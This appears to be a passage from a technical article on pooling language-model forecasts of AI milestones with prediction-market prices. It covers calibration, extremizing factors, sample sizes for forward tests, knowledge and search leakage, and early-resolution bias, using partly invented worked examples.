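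The gain from the fixed factor may be smaller than it appears in the table. The table's score of 0.1076 is also the published score for Bridgewater's complete system, which includes the supervising model. If the table is reporting the complete system, 0.0015 of the improvement came from the supervisor and 0.0049 from Platt scaling.

Metaculus found a larger gain, of 0.016, when it applied Platt scaling to bots' yes-or-no forecasts from two quarters of its tournaments. The gain alone doesn't show whether the scaling made forecasts more or less extreme, because the fitted factor can be above or below 1. Among the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, those that set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts tended to score higher, which hints that some forecasts were already too extreme.

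*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports systematic overconfidence in five models that answered 300 Kalshi questions without search. The worst result, GPT-5.2's, needs correcting because the model probably reported confidence in its own answer, when the prompt asked for the probability of Yes. It appeared to give probabilities above 90% to 104 events, of which a third happened. But only one of its 300 probabilities was below 50%, although its accuracy of 65% shows that it must often have answered No. Several of the other models show signs of the same confusion.

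Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts don't have this problem, but they were still overconfident. Applying √3 to the averages in Nel's ten probability bands would have worsened Claude's Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.247. Halving the log-odds would have improved it to about 0.219.

For Bridgewater's system, by contrast, the best factor in hindsight was 2.27. The two systems differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the different factors is search. Extremizing helps when a model has found good evidence but still hedges. If a model is guessing too confidently, its forecasts should instead move toward 50%. The right factor therefore depends on the forecasting system and the type of question, so √3 will not suit every language model.

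Murphy found that Platt scaling made no significant difference to BLF, a strong search system. When some sources have very lopsided outcomes, using a single curve for all questions can also make forecasts worse by pulling well-founded extreme ones toward the middle. Murphy therefore uses one factor for all sources and a separate constant for each, held close to zero unless the data clearly support a different value. The same structure would suit recalibrating AI milestone forecasts together with a larger set of other questions.

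### Before pooling or after

Recalibrating the model forecast before pooling corrects the model's own miscalibration, while recalibrating the pooled forecast corrects the underconfidence that comes from averaging. On the HLE question, with a price of 0.40, a model forecast of 0.60 and a weight of 0.3, the two corrections move the result in opposite directions.

| Where √3 is applied | Model forecast used | Final forecast |
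|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.600 | 0.460 |
| Before pooling | 0.669 | 0.481 |
| After pooling | 0.600 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.669 | 0.467 |

Applying the factor before pooling pushes the model's forecast further toward Yes, which raises the pooled forecast. Applying it after pooling pushes the pooled forecast, already below 50%, further toward No. Doing both nearly cancels out here, but on a question where both sources are at 10%, both adjustments would push toward No.

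The first correction also changes E and D, so the analyst has to make it before fitting the weight. Bridgewater's system ends with Platt scaling, so its weight of 0.33 applies to forecasts whose log-odds it has already multiplied by √3, not to raw chatbot probabilities.

Correcting the market price separately is harder to justify, because too few AI contracts have resolved to show whether prices run too high or too low.

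### When AI questions share a surprise

Extremizing is riskiest when many questions depend on the same unknown. Suppose an analyst gives 70% to each of many milestones due next year. There is a 75% chance that AI progress continues at its recent pace, in which case 85% of the milestones happen, and a 25% chance that it slows, in which case 25% happen. The overall chance is 70%, so the forecasts are right. Extremizing by a factor of √3 raises them to 81%.

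| Year | Milestones reached | Score at 70% | Score at 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | 85% | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Progress slows | 25% | 0.390 | 0.504 |
| Expected score | 70% | 0.210 | 0.223 |

The bolder forecasts score better in three years out of four but worse on average. Fitting the factor to one good year would be misleading, because 85% of the milestones forecast at 70% would be reached that year and the fitted factor would favor extremizing. More milestones from the same year would not correct this, since even two hundred questions provide only one observation of whether progress slowed.

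Agreement among several models doesn't remove this risk. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between the squared errors of their six models on questions after the cutoff, up from 0.42 on earlier questions. Some of that correlation is automatic, because forecasters who all hedge around 30% all get a large error when the answer is Yes. But the argument for extremizing depends on the forecasts using separate evidence, and models that draw on the same release notes don't meet that condition.

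### How much a reliability table can prove

In a reliability table like the invented one earlier, if the forecasts are calibrated, the observed share in each band has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of independent questions in the band. Here are four of the ten bands that Nel reports for Claude Opus 4.5, with that standard error added.

| Band | Questions | Average forecast | Resolved Yes | Standard error |
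|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% | 3.8 points |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 35.3% | 8.5 points |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64.1% | 72.4% | 8.9 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% | 5.1 points |

The gaps in the first and last rows are 3.7 and 4.9 standard errors, so the overconfidence at the extremes is real. The gap in the 60–70% row is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

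Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost always show some calibration error in a finite sample. With the accuracy of the earnings-call market, such a forecaster would have an error of around 0.03 on 856 independent contracts by chance alone, so the pool's 0.0666 and the market's 0.0651 are indistinguishable. On 60 questions split into ten bands, the error could be about 0.11, so three wide bands are more informative than ten narrow ones.

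### A procedure for the HLE question

The numbers below are invented, including a record of 60 resolved AI milestones with the same pool score and D as Bridgewater's liquid markets.

1. **Record both forecasts at the same time.** The midpoint between bid and ask is 0.40. The average of ten blind runs, each with the full rules in the prompt, is 0.60.

2. **Check the model's calibration on past milestones.** The record looks like this:

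| Forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Resolved Yes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 25 | 10% | 2 (8%) | 6 points |
| 30% to 70% | 10 | 50% | 6 (60%) | 16 points |
| Above 70% | 25 | 90% | 22 (88%) | 6 points |

Every gap is smaller than its standard error, so the gaps don't justify a correction. Applying the √3 correction would have worsened the Brier score from 0.117 to 0.122, if every forecast is treated as equal to its band's average. The HLE forecast stays at 60%, although it falls in the band with the fewest questions, where even a 20-point bias could go unnoticed.

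3. **Fit the weight and discount the record.** The 60 milestones give a fitted weight of 0.6. Many of them depended on the same few model releases, so the analyst counts them as 30 independent questions, which raises the standard error from 0.20 to 0.28. That discount is a judgment; a bootstrap by model release would give a better one.

4. **Combine the fit with the starting weight.** A starting weight of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2 counts for 25, and the fitted weight counts for 12.7. The result is (25 × 0.3 + 12.7 × 0.6) / 37.7 = 0.40. The model searched for current news and didn't see the price, so the starting weight suits it.

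5. **Pool.** The forecast is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.48.

6. **Check the pool's calibration in the same way.** If its table is as inconclusive as the model's, the pool stays as it is. Little depends on this for the HLE question, since √3 would only move 0.48 to 0.465. On a milestone with a pooled forecast of 10%, the same factor would give 2%, and the analyst would need much better evidence before using it.

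7. **Compare the result under other reasonable weights.** A weight of 0.2 gives 44% and a weight of 0.6 gives 52%. If a decision would change within that range, more work on the weight won't settle it, and the time is better spent finding out what GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon scored.

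## Testing the method on AI milestones

A test on AI milestones has to detect a small improvement, and several common shortcuts can produce a false one. Scoring old questions takes only days, but the model may already know the outcomes. A forward test, which collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, takes longer but avoids most of these problems.

### Setting up a forward test

The tester first sets a rule for choosing questions, so that nobody can drop awkward ones later. For example, the tester could take every Kalshi or Polymarket contract on a benchmark score, a time horizon or a named open problem on the first Monday of each month. Each contract must have both a bid and an ask, and a deadline within twelve months.

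For each contract, the tester saves the full rules, the midpoint price and a blind forecast within the same hour. The blind forecast is the average of ten runs with prediction-market sites blocked. It may still not be fully independent of traders, because the model may have trained on pages from those sites. Paleka and colleagues point to a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least bronze at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

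The price-informed forecast comes from a fresh session afterwards. It needs its own column and its own weight, because it already contains the price.

Before any outcome is known, the tester publishes a dated file with the model version, the prompt, the pooling weight, any recalibration curve and the date of the final scoring. If the developer retires the model, forecasts from its replacement start a new series. The file also names one main comparison, because testing five versions of the pool against six baselines gives thirty chances to find a good result by luck.

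### What the pool has to beat

| Baseline | What it means if the pool does no better |
|---|---|
| Raw market price | The model forecast isn't worth adding |
| Recalibrated market price | Correcting the price does the same job without a model |
| Model forecast alone | The price isn't worth adding |
| Equal weights | Choosing a weight was wasted effort |
| Market price averaged with a trend extrapolation | A trend line can replace the language model |

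The combined forecast should be compared mainly with the recalibrated price, because averaging can improve a biased price even if the model's forecasts carry no information. Suppose traders price half the contracts at 90% and half at 10%, but the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. If a model forecasts 50% for every contract, an average that gives it a quarter of the weight moves the prices to exactly 80% and 20%.

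| Forecast | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw market price | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.1700 |
| Useless model | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Pool with w = 0.3 | 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.1604 |
| Recalibrated price | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.1600 |

The pool beats the raw price by 0.0096, almost ten times the gain in the earnings-call study, although the model contributed no information. The pool doesn't beat the recalibrated price.

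Too few AI contracts have resolved for the tester to fit a recalibration curve to them alone. The tester can instead fit a single factor to a large set of other contracts from the same exchange, with similar times to deadline, and fix it in advance. A cruder check, which needs no fitting, is to replace the model forecast with a constant 50% and keep the weight the same. If that pool does as well as the real one, the model's forecasts were only pulling prices toward 50%.

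The trend baseline also needs a fixed rule, since the HLE extrapolations gave 19% or 44% depending on where the line started. It will be weak for many milestones. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements of AI progress came from METR's time-horizon program, so most of the available trends rest on one organization's tasks. Famous mathematical conjectures have no trend line, so the tester should compare the pool with the trend baseline only on questions that have a trend line.

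### How many questions the comparison needs

The market and the pool should be compared question by question, by subtracting the pool's squared error from the market's and averaging the differences. Some questions are hard for everyone, and subtracting removes most of that shared difficulty. *AIA Forecaster* illustrates this with a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the truth than a rival. Separate confidence intervals for the two scores would overlap almost completely, but the paired differences would all have the same sign.

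The differences are still noisy. In the invented HLE question, the price is 0.40 and the pooled forecast is 0.46. The pooled forecast scores 0.068 better than the price if the answer is Yes and 0.052 worse if it is No. Even if the true probability is 46%, the expected improvement is only 0.0036.

Pooling moves the forecast by w(l − m), and the squared error changes by about twice that step times the market's error. If the size of the disagreement is unrelated to the size of the market's error, the standard deviation of the differences is therefore roughly

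2w√(D × B_market).

Dividing by √N gives the standard error for N independent questions. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, so

N = (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)².

| | Earnings calls | Bridgewater's liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement D | 0.0145 | 0.045 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.1402 | 0.1106 |
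| Standard deviation of differences | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Gain from pooling | 0.0010 | 0.0049 |
| Standard error in the study | 0.0009 (856 contracts) | 0.0026 (322 markets) |
| Questions needed | About 5,700 | About 700 |

The gain in the earnings-call study was about one standard error, and Bridgewater's was just under two. Both sample sizes assume that the true gain equals the observed one. If the true gain is half as large and the disagreement is the same, the test needs four times as many questions.

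The independence assumption is also optimistic. Kim and colleagues had about twelve contracts per call. If the score differences within a call had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance would rise by a factor of 1 + 11.2 × 0.05 = 1.56, and the test would need about 8,900 contracts from more than 700 calls.

Testing a smaller weight on the model forecast increases statistical power. With Bridgewater's figures, halving the weight to 0.165 keeps three quarters of the gain but halves the noise, which cuts the number of questions needed from 700 to about 310. The smaller weight is worse for forecasting if 0.33 is right, but it makes it easier to tell whether the model forecast is worth adding at all.

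### One proof can settle many contracts

AI milestones provide far fewer independent cases than contracts. Coinrithm's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* copies a Manifold market with 15 deadlines for the same event. A single qualifying proof in 2026 settles every deadline from the start of 2027 onward.

The problems are also connected. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, on a Sunday in July 2026, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In an account quoted on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI says that a jump in model performance and rumors of two solved Millennium problems inspired its own attempt.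 Either cause is enough to make the outcomes dependent, because a better model can solve several problems and news of one solution prompts other teams to attempt others.

Contracts on the same event may settle differently. The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). A contract that requires only a computer-checked proof would pay now, while one that requires the prize would not. The tester should score each contract by its own settlement, because its price was a forecast of that settlement, but group the contracts together when calculating the uncertainty.

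In an invented test with 40 contracts, the market priced each of the 14 mathematics contracts at 5%, the model gave each 15%, and all 14 resolved Yes. With w = 0.3, the pooled forecast was 8%, which reduced the squared error on each of these contracts by 0.056 compared with the market price.

| Group | Contracts | Average gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
| Solved mathematics problems | 14 | +0.056 |
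| First model release | 8 | +0.020 |
| Second model release | 8 | −0.010 |
| Third model release | 6 | −0.015 |
| End-of-year leaderboard | 4 | +0.010 |
| All contracts | 40 | +0.020 |

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, treating the contracts as independent gives a standard error of 0.008. The gain then looks significant, at 2.6 standard errors. Without the mathematics group, the gain drops to 0.001.

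When a bootstrap resamples whole groups, the mathematics group is missing from about a third of the draws, and the average gain is negative in roughly one draw in seven. The evidence is therefore much weaker than 2.6 standard errors suggests. Five groups are too few for the bootstrap to be reliable, so the tester should also report the result with the largest group left out.

Choosing the groups takes judgment. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) groups market questions by source and month. For AI milestones, grouping by model release or solved problem seems to better match how the questions are connected. A sensible approach is to calculate the interval with both groupings and use the wider one.

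Dependence also makes it risky to pick the forecasting model with the best recent record. Paleka and colleagues explain that a forecaster who bets everything on one unknown that affects many questions, such as an election result, is more likely to top a leaderboard than one who reports honest probabilities. After 2026, the model with the best record on AI milestones may be the one that always predicts fast progress. Only a test over several separate periods, including one of slower progress, could distinguish this tendency from skill.

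### How many milestones have resolved

Nobody seems to have published a count of resolved AI-milestone contracts, but the available collections suggest there are few. Paleka and colleagues list 6,402 ForecastBench questions, including 259 on science and technology. Only 81 of those 259 came from Manifold or Polymarket and so had a market price, and not all 81 were about AI. Douven looked for well-traded questions on any subject that had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Manifold supplied 254, but Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus had too few that met the criteria.

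At a guess, 60 to 200 AI-milestone contracts with a usable price have resolved, and they depend on 20 to 40 separate events. Costa's audit, though incomplete, lists 62 notable AI systems released up to August 2026. Even a priced question about every one of them would have covered only 62 releases.

If the evidence amounts to 40 independent questions with Bridgewater's D and market score, the standard error of the gain is 0.0074, and the gain must be at least 0.021 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At that level of disagreement, the most that any linear pool could gain over the better of its two inputs is D/4, or 0.011, just over half that. If 40 independent questions resolved each year, reaching 700 would take over 17 years, and reaching 310 with the smaller weight would take about eight.

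### Leakage in tests on old questions

Those waiting times make old questions tempting. But the gains in question are so small that a little leakage can produce them.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't stop that knowledge from leaking into its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, although their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything after the cutoff. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives a likely cause in models' inability to reliably judge the dates of their own knowledge.

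Part of the 52% may reflect harder questions. A better comparison tests two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Some of the difference on the late-2024 questions could still be legitimate, since newer training data also contains more useful background.

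GPT-5.1's cutoff falls about seven months before the first call in the earnings-call study, so any leakage in that study most likely came through the news search.

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, is inconclusive. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after training ended. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which would normally look like leakage. They did better because they knew more about the period just after their cutoffs.

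To measure how much leakage improves forecasts, they trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the model's Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04. If the model has a 30% weight in the pool, a 0.01 improvement in its score would improve the pool's by roughly 0.003, three times the earnings-call gain. The experiment used one fairly small model, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

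A tester could also easily mistake leakage for real information that the price lacks, because leakage helps most where the market was badly wrong. Suppose the market and the model both give 5% to an event that then happens. If a leak moves the model's forecast halfway to the right answer, to 52.5%, its squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.23. That is three quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the answer outright. If both forecasts had been 95%, there would have been almost nothing to gain.

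Zhang and Stadie's better methods for detecting leakage compare a model with one known to be free of it, or look for a sudden jump in accuracy at the training cutoff. They found such a jump for GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage in several other models. But the tests could reliably detect only leakage effects of about 0.05 or more, so they can't rule out leakage as the source of a gain of 0.005.

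Web search is another way for later information to leak into a forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 pages per question using the search engines' date filters.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a major clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
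| Revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

They then gave a model web pages for 93 questions where a Google search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained a major clue or the answer itself.

Edited pages were a common cause of leakage. One was a missile database first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. On other pages, the article was old but a sidebar linked to recent news. A page can also leak by omission, as when a timeline that runs to 2025 doesn't mention a war. Bridgewater's researchers asked a search tool for a share price as of July 2024 and got one from July 2025, taken from a live display. Their leakage rate of 1.65% is a share of search results, so it isn't comparable with El Lahib and colleagues' rates, which are shares of questions.

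AI milestones are probably worse than average in this respect. The most useful page for the HLE question is a leaderboard, which shows today's scores whatever date the search specifies. A test on old questions should use copies of pages saved before the forecast date. It should also include only questions that resolved after the model's release, since stated training cutoffs can be wrong by a few months. In Douven's results, the frontier models' advantage over small models fell from 35.8% on the original questions to 8.9% on those that resolved after every model's cutoff.

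### Contracts that resolve early

Scoring only the contracts that have resolved so far produces too many Yes outcomes, because a contract can resolve Yes before the deadline but usually can't resolve No until then. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another just from knowing that the questions had already resolved.

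The bias can reverse a result. Suppose 100 milestones each have a true 40% chance of being reached by a deadline two years away, and the successes arrive at a steady rate. The market price is correctly 40%, and the model's forecast is 60%.

| Scored after | Yes | No | Market | Model | Pool with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10 | 0 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 | 0.2916 |
| Two years | 40 | 60 | 0.2400 | 0.2800 | 0.2436 |

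After six months, the model looks far better than the market, and the pool appears to gain 0.068. By the deadline, the market has the best score and the pool is slightly worse. More contracts would not have helped, because the early sample would still have contained only successes.

The remedy is to score a contract only after its deadline, even if it resolved Yes long before. The rule is as necessary in a forward test as in a test on old questions. It excludes contracts that run to 2028 or 2030 from any result published in 2027, even contracts on mathematics problems that AI has already solved.

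### Supporting or rejecting the method

The tester also has to decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra work. Suppose the threshold is 0.002, about 2% of a typical market score. The intervals below are invented examples of the pool's gain over the recalibrated price, with contracts grouped by event.

| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.009 | Supports the method |
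| −0.009 to −0.001 | Rejects it at this weight |
| −0.001 to 0.001 | Rejects it in practice, since any gain is too small to matter |
| −0.010 to 0.019 | Undecided |

A supporting result should also hold when the largest group is left out, and the pool should do better than the model alone. If the pool beats the raw price but a precise comparison shows no worthwhile gain over the recalibrated price, the analyst should correct the price and drop the model. If averaging the price with a trend line does just as well, the language model is unnecessary.

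Rejecting a weight of 0.3 doesn't rule out a smaller one, because a pool can lose to the market just because it gives the model more than twice the best weight. The regression slope from the same data estimates the best weight, but the tester would have to check that estimate on new questions.

With 40 independent questions, the interval would extend about 0.015 either side of the estimate, so the first year's result would almost certainly be inconclusive. An inconclusive result would not justify abandoning the weight borrowed from other markets or trusting it more.
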